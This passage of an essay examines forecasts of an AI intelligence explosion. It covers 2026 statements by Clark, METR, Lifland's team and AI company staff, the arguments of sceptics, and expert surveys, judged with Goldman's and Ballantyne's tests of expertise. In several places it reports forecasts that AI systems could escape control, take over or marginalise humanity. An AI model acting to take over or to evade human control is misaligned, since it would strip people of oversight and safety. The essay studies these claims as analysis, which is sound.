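| Progress becomes ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation | If *r* stays high and nothing else gets in the way | Conditional |
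| An intelligence explosion happens | "Could", "might soon" | Possible |
| An explosion quickly produces highly capable or superhuman AI | "Would" | Conditional |
| AI marginalises humanity or drives it extinct | "Could potentially", "at the extreme" | Possible |

The authors assume one of the five claims in the full forecast, that smarter-than-human minds are possible. They give a rough date for automated research but none for superhuman minds. Their claim about speed is conditional, and they treat the loss of humanity's place as a danger. With sixty more years of evidence, these 22 people are more cautious than Good, who used the word "unquestionably" about the explosion itself.

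GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, published a summary titled *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* on the same day as the paper. The summary is a little bolder than the original. It describes "superintelligent" systems, while the paper uses "superhuman" and explains in a note that such systems might surpass people in some fields and not in others.

### Clark's estimate and the staff statement

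In *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark went further than the joint paper. He gave a 60% or higher chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, by which he means an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He called this a reluctant view and did not expect such a system in 2026.

Clark argues that AI advances mostly when people make a successful system bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and only rarely through brilliant ideas. He argues that AI already does much of this work, but he was less sure that it could replace researchers who have original ideas. His evidence for that was modest. A team had tried a Google model on about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which the team found interesting. The evidence has since become much stronger. In November,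 Patel (2026) reported in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

Unlike Hawking, Clark gave his forecast a date and a probability. But it covers only the start of recursive self-improvement. Clark would be right if an AI built a slightly better successor every six months, even if this never led to an intelligence explosion. If we accept his 60%, then give even odds that automated research will make progress dramatically faster and even odds that this will then replace or transform humanity, the probability of the whole sequence is 15%.

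The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), claims much less, though it has many more signatories. By the end of the month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and that there is "a real risk" of progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Like Hawking's 2001 warning of a "real danger", the statement claims only that this could happen.

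The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Euronews' headline, *The people building AI now want governments to slow down the AI race* (2026), goes further than that request. The signatories wanted society to have the option of slowing down, and an employee can support that without expecting an intelligence explosion.

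The personal comments below the statement show how much the signatories differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thought the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger of Google began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". Electricity transformed the world over decades, slowly enough for people to follow what was happening. It would be a mistake to attribute Gao's view to all 1,171 signatories.

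### People who changed their minds in November

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. On 5 November it estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

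Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather sack all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates had been the earliest on the team, had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. The team has now returned to the year in its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, after moving to later dates. They wrote the update in a hurry and said that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusion.

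Patel is a podcaster and not a scientist, but he explains his change of mind in detail. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and finds 2027 plausible. Paul Christiano helped develop a standard way of training AI from human feedback. In November he warned that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Christiano wants a pause until methods for controlling AI are much better.

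Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the revisions go in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also wonders why anyone needed METR's report, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Lifland's team and Patel both rely on that report, so their revisions are largely based on the same study of one company and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

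These forecasts also concern different kinds of AI. The headline of Croxton's (2026) *'I was seriously wrong'* refers to experts who say "superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". That fits Patel's forecast, which is about AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. The AI that Lifland's team expects in 2027 has to surpass people only at AI research, though they think much broader abilities would follow.

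### What the sceptics dispute

A sceptic can reject one part of the forecast and accept the rest. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the belief that AI will soon speed up its own improvement from the beliefs that superintelligence will quickly follow and that it will then transform the world very fast. He points out that each belief combines a direction with a speed and a scale. Rees similarly distinguished the direction of change from its rate, and most of the critics' objections are to the rate.

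Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its ethics, is the most dismissive. On 13 September, in *AI will not "launch" again* (Bryson, 2026), she wrote that AI would not "launch" in the next six months, a forecast that can be checked in March 2027. She added that one could say superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years that people have had writing, which let human societies do far more than any individual could. She thinks the urgent problems are elections, war, climate and inequality, and that "AI" is a bad name for them.

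Bryson therefore disputes an imminent date and the idea of a sudden break. She accepts that intelligence beyond a single human's can exist, since by her definition it already does. Her comparison with writing can also be used to argue against her. Hawking also thought that writing had made change far quicker than genes alone could, and he concluded that another jump might follow. Bryson calls the post a rant, and she writes much more in it about why other problems matter than about why automated research would fail to speed up AI. Even if her forecast proves right, an explosion in 2028 would still be possible.

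Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had already set out a more developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think it is a mistake to treat it like a separate species. They therefore dispute that machines will take our place, and above all that the change will be fast. They expect it to be slow because new methods have to become useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. For instance, an AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to take it for months before doctors knew whether it worked.

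Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Chan and colleagues write in the September paper that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. But Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want governments to make society more resilient, whereas Chan and colleagues also want ways to slow the research itself.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and has publicly disagreed with them for years. He accepts that machines will eventually be smarter than people in every field. But he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would not arrive as a sudden event and would take at least a decade. He thinks models trained mainly on text lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world. He also rejects the prediction that machines will seize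 power, and has long argued that people who fear this are projecting human nature onto machines.

LeCun gave that interview more than two years before METR's report, and AI has since done things that few people expected from the kind of models he criticised. But the ten years he gave don't end until 2034, and success in mathematics doesn't show that a machine understands the physical world. Like Rees's remarks about clumsy robots, LeCun's objection matters less for machines that only have to write code.

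These disputes depend on what AI research is like. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that high benchmark scores are a poor guide to how useful AI is in real work. Most of the tests in METR's measurement had clear goals and checkable results, so they would not reveal a weakness at open-ended work. Patel accepts that AI still shows little sign of asking deep new questions, but he thinks AI research hardly needs them. A company can find out whether a new recipe trains a better model by trying it. If he is right, the skill AI used to solve hard mathematical problems is most of what the intelligence explosion requires. If progress instead depends on choosing which problems are worth years of work, the easy stages of research could become much faster while the hard ones still depended on people.

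### How the new statements differ from the old ones

Clark and Lifland's team give much closer dates than Hawking, Rees or Kaku. Hawking allowed a hundred years for computers to overtake humans, Rees usually thinks in centuries, and Kaku put conscious machines after 2070. Clark's date is the end of 2028 and the Lifland team's is 2027, so readers will soon be able to check both forecasts. A miss would not by itself show that Clark's estimate was wrong, because he put the chance at 60%.

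The newer authors also explain how the change would happen in enough detail for others to check. Critics could answer Hawking's "ever-increasing rate" only by saying that the rate might not increase, but critics of the five-week scenario can argue that *r* is below 1 or that experiments will run short of computing power. A laboratory could collect data on either objection.

Pachocki and Clark know things that the public doesn't, because they work at companies that use their newest systems internally before releasing them. This makes their opinions better informed but harder to check. METR judged that faster growth in the computing power used for training could not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence. Chan and colleagues want companies to report such data to governments and outside auditors. Clark, however, wrote that he had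 reasoned mainly from public information, so outsiders can examine most of his evidence.

Insiders also gain or lose money and reputation depending on what people believe about AI. Investors may pay more for a company that seems close to automating its own research, and at least five of the September paper's 22 authors have positions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta. But the paper calls for audits, safety requirements and possibly limits on how fast AI may improve. These would cost the companies money, and a firm that only wanted to impress investors would probably ask for less. Rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead, and the paper warns that a badly designed system could let a government slow every firm except one it favours.

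Hinton has less to gain, since he left Google in 2023. That year he told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. In a post on 3 October 2026, he wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon, according to Dong Jing's *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*. The sceptics have stakes too. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops a different kind of AI, and it will look like a better investment if today's models prove a dead end.

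## Scientists left off the usual lists, and surveys of experts

Clark and LeCun disagree about the same technology, so a writer who wants a famous name can quote one and leave out the other. Lists of distinguished supporters often come from someone who already expects a Singularity, looks for well-known people who agree, and stops when the list is long enough. Even if every quotation is accurate, such a list doesn't show how common the view is. If only one prominent scientist in fifty expected a Singularity, a writer who knew the views of a thousand could still name twenty, and readers would see the same twenty names if the other 980 agreed.

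Readers can partly correct for this by looking up scientists whom a list's compiler had no reason to include. Surveys are meant to do better by questioning people who were not chosen for their opinions.

### Ten answers from 2008

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the Singularity, for which it asked ten prominent people, mostly technologists, whether and when one would occur. *The Singularity* (2008), a science blogger's summary, counts only three who expected it within 70 years. These were John Casti, who builds computer simulations of things like stock markets, and the technology entrepreneurs Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman. They meant different things by it. Casti expected the end of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, while Fruchterman found a major shift in the rate of technological change plausible.

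Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, is the most awkward of the other seven for enthusiasts, because Vinge and Kurzweil both relied on the trend named after him. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), Moore calls himself a sceptic and says a Singularity is unlikely, at least for a long time. He adds, "I don't know why I feel that way," but then gives a reason. He says evolution gave people much more than intellect, including hands that can manipulate things, and he couldn't see machines closing that gap even if they became intellectually more capable than humans. Like Rees's remark about shoelaces, this doesn't rule out machines surpassing human intellect, the ability an intelligence explosion would need most.

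Asked when the Singularity would occur, the psychologist Steven Pinker answered "Never, ever". He argued that being able to imagine a future doesn't show that it is likely or even possible, and pointed to the domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars predicted in his childhood, none of which arrived. He added that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. He was right that imagination isn't evidence, but his examples are selective, because people in those years also imagined Moon landings and video calls, which did arrive.

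Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and then a company that models the brain's cortex, expected machines more intelligent than humans and thought they might come quickly. But he said there would be "no runaway growth in intelligence", because exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time, and because intelligence depends on training and experience as well as design. Selective quotation could put him on a list of either supporters or skeptics of the Singularity.

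Some of the other reasons were weaker. T. J. Rodgers, who ran a chip company, compared the Singularity to extraterrestrial life, saying we would have seen it by now if it were there. That might be evidence against Singularities on other planets, but not against a first one on Earth. Gordon Bell of Microsoft basically supported the idea but had trouble seeing the specific steps toward it. The investor Esther Dyson was interested only in a singularity that came from biology.

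Glenn Zorpette, the editor who compiled IEEE Spectrum's list, also had opinions about the Singularity, and they were fairly clearly skeptical. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, he complains that the emperor "isn't wearing anything" and writes that most of the people he invited to contribute articles were not on record as embracing or rejecting "singularity dogma". But he gave Vinge the last word, and Vinge stood by his date of 2030. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, another contributor, expected truly intelligent machines eventually but strongly suspected that they wouldn't exist before 2030. He thought they would arrive gradually, so that the Singularity would be "a period, not an event".

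IEEE Spectrum repeated the exercise with new people in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). Crowder (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one expert expected computers to match the brain by 2029, while another thought it would take "maybe many hundred years". The ten answers from 2008 show that anyone could have compiled an impressive list of skeptics. But we can't infer from them how common either view was, and hardly any of the ten were professional AI researchers.

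### Hofstadter changes his mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told IEEE Spectrum that a Singularity might happen someday, but probably not in "the next couple of centuries", because life and intelligence were far more complex than believers thought. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008), he said that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, it "certainly would spell the end of human life".

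In June 2022 Hofstadter was still unimpressed by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. He wrote in the Economist that he and a friend had asked it when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it gave a date in 2016. He called its answers to such nonsense questions "cluelessly clueless". About a year later, after trying its successors, he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that humans would soon be eclipsed. He had expected this to take hundreds of years, and he said it depressed him.

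His change of mind counts for more than another enthusiast's agreement, because he gave up a position he had defended for decades and clearly disliked the new one. But he gave no date and not much of an argument. He was reacting to how well chatbots wrote and conversed, which is stronger evidence of what AI could already do than of how fast machines would improve themselves. Anyone who cites his 2008 answer against the Singularity should also cite the 2023 one.

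### The AAAI panel of 2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, gathered a panel on long-term AI futures at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI president, led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The members were leading AI researchers, unlike most of the people IEEE Spectrum questioned. Their interim report that August recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They still wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion.

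The 2009 panel's report is probably the best record of what senior AI researchers thought at the time, though a joint report tends to hide disagreement among its members. It is also out of date. In the September 2026 paper, Horvitz, Chan and 20 others argue that an intelligence explosion might come soon. This isn't quite a reversal, since one can call an explosion possible and still be sceptical of it. But the group would be unlikely to have written policy advice about an explosion if they viewed it as the panel did in 2009.

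### Paul Allen and Kurzweil

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had paid for a large brain research institute in Seattle. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in Technology Review. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes past progress. Such laws hold until they stop holding.
2. Faster computers aren't enough for a Singularity. People also need much cleverer software, and to write it they must first understand how human thought works.
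3. Understanding of that kind doesn't grow exponentially. The more researchers learn about the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so progress slows. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.
4. A Singularity by 2045 would therefore take breakthroughs that nobody can foresee.

They accepted that the brain is finite and that people could eventually understand it. But they expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

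Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week or so later. He said software had improved too, and cited a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 from faster hardware and 43,000 from better algorithms. On the brain's complexity, he pointed out that the human genome contains about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million because so much of it repeats, and that the inherited design of a brain can't contain more information than that. He thought much of the brain's apparent intricacy came from repeating the same patterns.

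The planning example shows that algorithms can improve very quickly, but it is one problem and Kurzweil chose it. The size of the genome does limit how much information a baby's brain can inherit, but not how hard that information is to decipher, because a short program can behave in ways nobody can work out by reading it.

Like Bostrom in 1998, both men expected advanced AI to depend heavily on understanding the brain. AI has mostly advanced without that understanding, so the second step of Allen's argument is now much weaker. But the complexity brake still matters because it can also apply to AI research, where it corresponds to *β* in the September paper.

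### From chosen names to samples

A survey doesn't depend on a compiler's choice of names if the organisers fix a group in advance, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and write to all of them. Early polls were more casual. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "Never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years.

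*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the first widely cited survey of experts. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Later surveys by AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute used larger groups and different definitions of human-level AI.

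Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report two waves of the AI Impacts survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 wave, they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Grace ran another wave in 2024 and still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The newest results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI scientists, industry experts, economists and policy researchers, who answer questions every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also includes forecasts from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

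| Survey | Date | Response | What counts as human-level AI | Even odds by (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012 to 2013 | 31% | Does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | Summer 2022 | 17% | Does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 15% | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Standing panel | Outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

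These dates don't form a trend, because each team asked about a different level of AI, and Müller and Bostrom's was the lowest. The institute's date also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. A 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption means an overall chance of about 40%.

A sample can still lean one way if enthusiasts answer more often. In the Müller and Bostrom survey, 65% of the people from the general-AI conferences replied, against 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. The conference group made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. Asked which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level AI, 46% of the conference group and none of the most cited authors chose whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a brain that mind uploading would need.

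The clearest change over time is between Grace's two waves, because her team asked the same question in both. The date for even odds moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. The institute's panel has shifted less. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked experts how AI's effect by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. Their average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10.

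In May 2026, as the panel was finishing its answers, Clark published his forecast for the end of 2028. He forecast a narrower achievement than the panel did, but people who read only the well-known forecasters of 2026 would think experts expected all of this much sooner than the median panellist did. None of these surveys is recent enough to include reactions to METR's November report.

### What experts say about an explosion

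A Singularity requires both human-level AI and very fast change afterwards, so a predicted date for human-level AI doesn't show whether respondents expect a Singularity. Both academic surveys also asked respondents to assume that human-level AI exists and say what would follow within two years and within thirty.

| What would follow | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|
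| Machines greatly surpass every human in most professions (Müller and Bostrom) | 10% | 75% |
| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions (Grace and colleagues) | 10% | 60% |
| Technology advances dramatically faster worldwide (Grace and colleagues) | 20% | 80% |

Most respondents to the Müller and Bostrom survey thought a sudden jump unlikely and a large change within a working lifetime likely. Kurzweil's critics could cite the first finding and his admirers the second. The most cited researchers in the survey were more doubtful than the general-AI group. They gave a sudden jump a 5% chance and a large change within a working lifetime a 50% chance, compared with the general-AI group's 15% and 90%.

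Grace's team also asked how likely an argument for rapid, AI-driven progress was to be "broadly correct". In the argument, AI systems do nearly all research and development, which speeds up technological progress, including in AI. This feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median answer was an even chance in both 2022 and 2023.

This is the closest the whole field has come to voting on Good's argument, but the result is easy to exaggerate. The argument is an "if" statement about what the loop "could" do, so a respondent can think it sound without expecting the loop ever to start. The same respondents gave only a 20% chance to dramatically faster progress within two years of human-level AI. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave the possibility "substantial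 credence".

In 2023 the researchers' median answers were a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, and a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of human-level AI. Multiplying these gives a rough 5% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2047 and vastly superhuman AI follows within two years. Allowing thirty years for the second step raises the chance to 30%. Multiplying medians from different questions isn't strictly valid, but the sixfold difference comes almost entirely from the time allowed for the second step. The median answers about speed hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, except that the 60% in the table had been 50%. Researchers' estimates of when human-level AI would arrive changed much more.

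The survey questions about humans being replaced cover only disasters. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question, that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The questions don't cover the futures Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to, in which people welcome their successors or merge with them.

The Forecasting Research Institute devoted a survey round in November and December 2025 to the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, but the forecasts it published are about signs of one. In its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems by solving five,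 since the set had only 15.

In an earlier wave, the institute asked about a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030 and at first reported the average answer, 23%, as a probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed why this was wrong. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. A panellist might answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of the panel would say so, or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The average therefore isn't the experts' probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected its report.

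### Twenty-five interviews

Surveys give numbers but few reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report some reasons in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, based on interviews from August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The interviewer defined an intelligence explosion much as Good did.

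Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Nearly all accepted that AI might one day improve itself without help. (The paper gives the number who rejected this as one in one place and two in another.) But 16 of the interviews contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas for them, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a machine can produce any number of both.

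Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Participants attributed this partly to what each group gets to see, since people inside the companies had watched confident objections fail every couple of years. They also described social pressure on both sides. One doctoral student said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At the companies, managers encourage the discussion, believers are more likely to apply for jobs, and investors like to hear about rapid progress. A list of supporters drawn from the companies would therefore reflect this selection.

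The proportions mean little, because Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. They tried to include people who disagreed, but someone who had never thought about the subject was unlikely to be interviewed. The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, which are mostly the obstacles that Chan and colleagues later listed.

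### Silence, wording and an air of science

The obvious objection to the 2023 survey is that 85% of the people Grace's team contacted didn't take part. At least half of those who answered the question about the explosion argument gave it an even chance or better. If all the nonrespondents would have given it lower odds, the true share among everyone contacted would be about 7.5%, and if none of them would have, it would be 92.5%. How well the result represents the whole group therefore depends on whether nonrespondents think like respondents, and we can learn almost nothing about that from the response rate alone.

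Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the respondents probably represent the researchers invited. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and her team paid people to take part, so believers had little reason to answer more often than sceptics. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction, 5%, as everyone else, though this comparison doesn't cover the intelligence explosion argument. People who took their first degree in Asia answered less often and expected human-level AI sooner, so a fuller sample might have produced earlier dates. These are good replies, and enthusiasts seem unlikely to account for most of the result.

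Wording is a much bigger problem. In 2023 Grace's team asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two should happen at about the same time, but the dates given even odds were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Even for tasks, researchers who named a year for a 50% chance put it 17 years away on average, while the answers of those who gave chances for fixed years implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues report these differences, and say that such large effects suggest even the combined answers aren't an accurate guide. A date from one of these surveys should come with an error of several decades, which newspapers tend to leave out.

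Critics also say the surveys make speculation look scientific. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who connects such work with effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the research on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to that movement, helped pay for Grace's survey. Grace answers that money for this work is easy to find and that much of it went to the respondents. Funders could influence the choice of questions more easily than the answers of 2,778 respondents.

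A stronger version of the charge doesn't depend on money. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that experts who disagree about transformative AI mostly disagree about history and how technology changes over the long run, and that technical knowledge can't settle this. If so, machine-learning researchers' expertise may not qualify them to forecast it, however many are surveyed. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Grace fairly uses that figure to show that ideologues didn't dominate the survey, but it also suggests that most of the answers were quick guesses.

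Grace concedes that the forecasts are probably unreliable. She defends them by arguing that governments have to guess about AI anyway, and that the answers disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The second point is right, because a survey is direct evidence of what researchers believe. The typical AI researcher gives the argument for an intelligence explosion an even chance of being correct, so it is now hard to call the idea fringe or to say that AI researchers expected an explosion.

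A fair sample of experts doesn't guarantee that their beliefs are accurate. In 2025 a quarter of the institute's experts gave at most a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI solved one in 2026. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, opened its online survey to anyone, a method that attracts enthusiasts. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents' median date for human-level AI was 2030, some twenty years before the expert panel's. Their forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 were about right.

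## Whether the speakers were experts, and how earlier forecasts turned out

The experts who doubted that AI would soon solve a famous mathematical problem knew a lot about AI. Predicting when AI will reach a given level of ability is a separate skill, and the full forecast also requires knowledge of physics, economics and politics. No speaker so far is an expert on all five claims.

| Claim | Knowledge it needs most | Speakers who have it | Speakers who judged it from outside |
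|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter-than-human minds are physically possible | Physics | Hawking, Rees, Kaku | Minsky, Moravec, Bostrom |
| Such minds will exist some day | AI research, especially machine learning, and the economics of who would pay | Minsky, Moravec, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, for the AI research | Hawking, Rees, Kaku, Bostrom |
| They will exist by a given date | Skill at forecasting, shown by a scored record | None of the famous scientists | Good, Minsky, Moravec, Hawking, Kaku |
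| The change will be fast | Machine learning for the mechanism, economics for the speed | Hinton and Bengio for the mechanism, Hanson for the economics | Good, Hawking, Bostrom |
| The change will replace humans or transform them | Biology, politics and methods of controlling AI | Nobody for the whole claim | Hawking, Rees, Moravec, Bostrom |

Hawking was best qualified to judge the first claim, which few people in this dispute deny. Moravec comes closest to having a track record of predicting dates, since his forecast of cheap computing power held up, but it concerned only hardware.

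### What a layperson can check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how people who can't follow a technical dispute should choose between experts. He distinguishes being an expert, which means knowing many truths about a subject and being able to answer new questions about it, from having a reputation as one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

1. The arguments the experts give, and how well they answer their rivals.
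2. How many other experts agree with them.
3. Their credentials, and what other experts think of them.
4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

A layperson usually can't tell whether *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1, but she can notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other ignores them. Goldman considers this an indirect sign of expertise. Moravec does well on this test because he replied to Hanson's objections in detail, as do Chan and colleagues, who set out the main obstacles to their own scenario. But Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show that someone is good at debating.

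Counting supporters is harder than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, a follower's agreement adds nothing to his word. A second person's agreement counts as extra evidence only if

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

Someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, whether he is right or wrong, still fails this test. Kaku's date for the Singularity fails too, because he was only reporting Kurzweil's. A scientist who had looked for mistakes in Kurzweil's reasoning and found none would pass.

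Credentials are of limited help in judging these forecasts. Hawking's came from physicists judging his work in physics. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun share a Turing Award but disagree, so a layperson can't use the award to decide which of them to believe.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Interests may also bias staff at AI companies. Goldman thinks a bias that affects a whole field is harder to detect, because the experts a layperson would ask for a second opinion share it.

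He suggests that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson who sees someone get many such predictions right can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something about it.

No one can check the forecast of a Singularity by 2045 in the same way until 2045. Until then, readers have to judge a forecaster by earlier forecasts on similar subjects, and Hawking left very few. The clearest are his two forecasts of a complete unified theory, each made at even odds, and both failed. A forecaster whose odds were exactly right would see two such forecasts fail a quarter of the time, so the failures are weak evidence about Hawking's judgement either way.

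### Experts outside their own field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) discusses experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers ran studies and found no such benefits, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

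By Ballantyne's definition, an expert needs both the evidence in a field and the skill to interpret it. A brilliant physicist may lack that skill in another field. Psychologists have found that skills often fail to carry over even between similar tasks. In one study, Brazilian children could do arithmetic while selling corn and peanuts in the street, but couldn't solve similar problems with pencil and paper in a school setting. People who know little about a subject also tend not to realise how little they know.

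This criticism applies less to Hawking and Rees than to some people who cite them. Ballantyne objects to confident opinions about another field, but accepts that outsiders may look into its questions. Rees admitted he was no expert on AI, and much of the confidence in Hawking's supposed predictions came from the people reporting them.

Ballantyne also says that experts can stay within their field by making conditional claims of the form "if another field shows this, then that follows". Hawking's argument about particles is close to this, with the condition "if thinking is a kind of computation". His claim that a self-improving AI would leave humans behind is also conditional, but it concerns AI research, so the conditional form doesn't bring it within a physicist's expertise.

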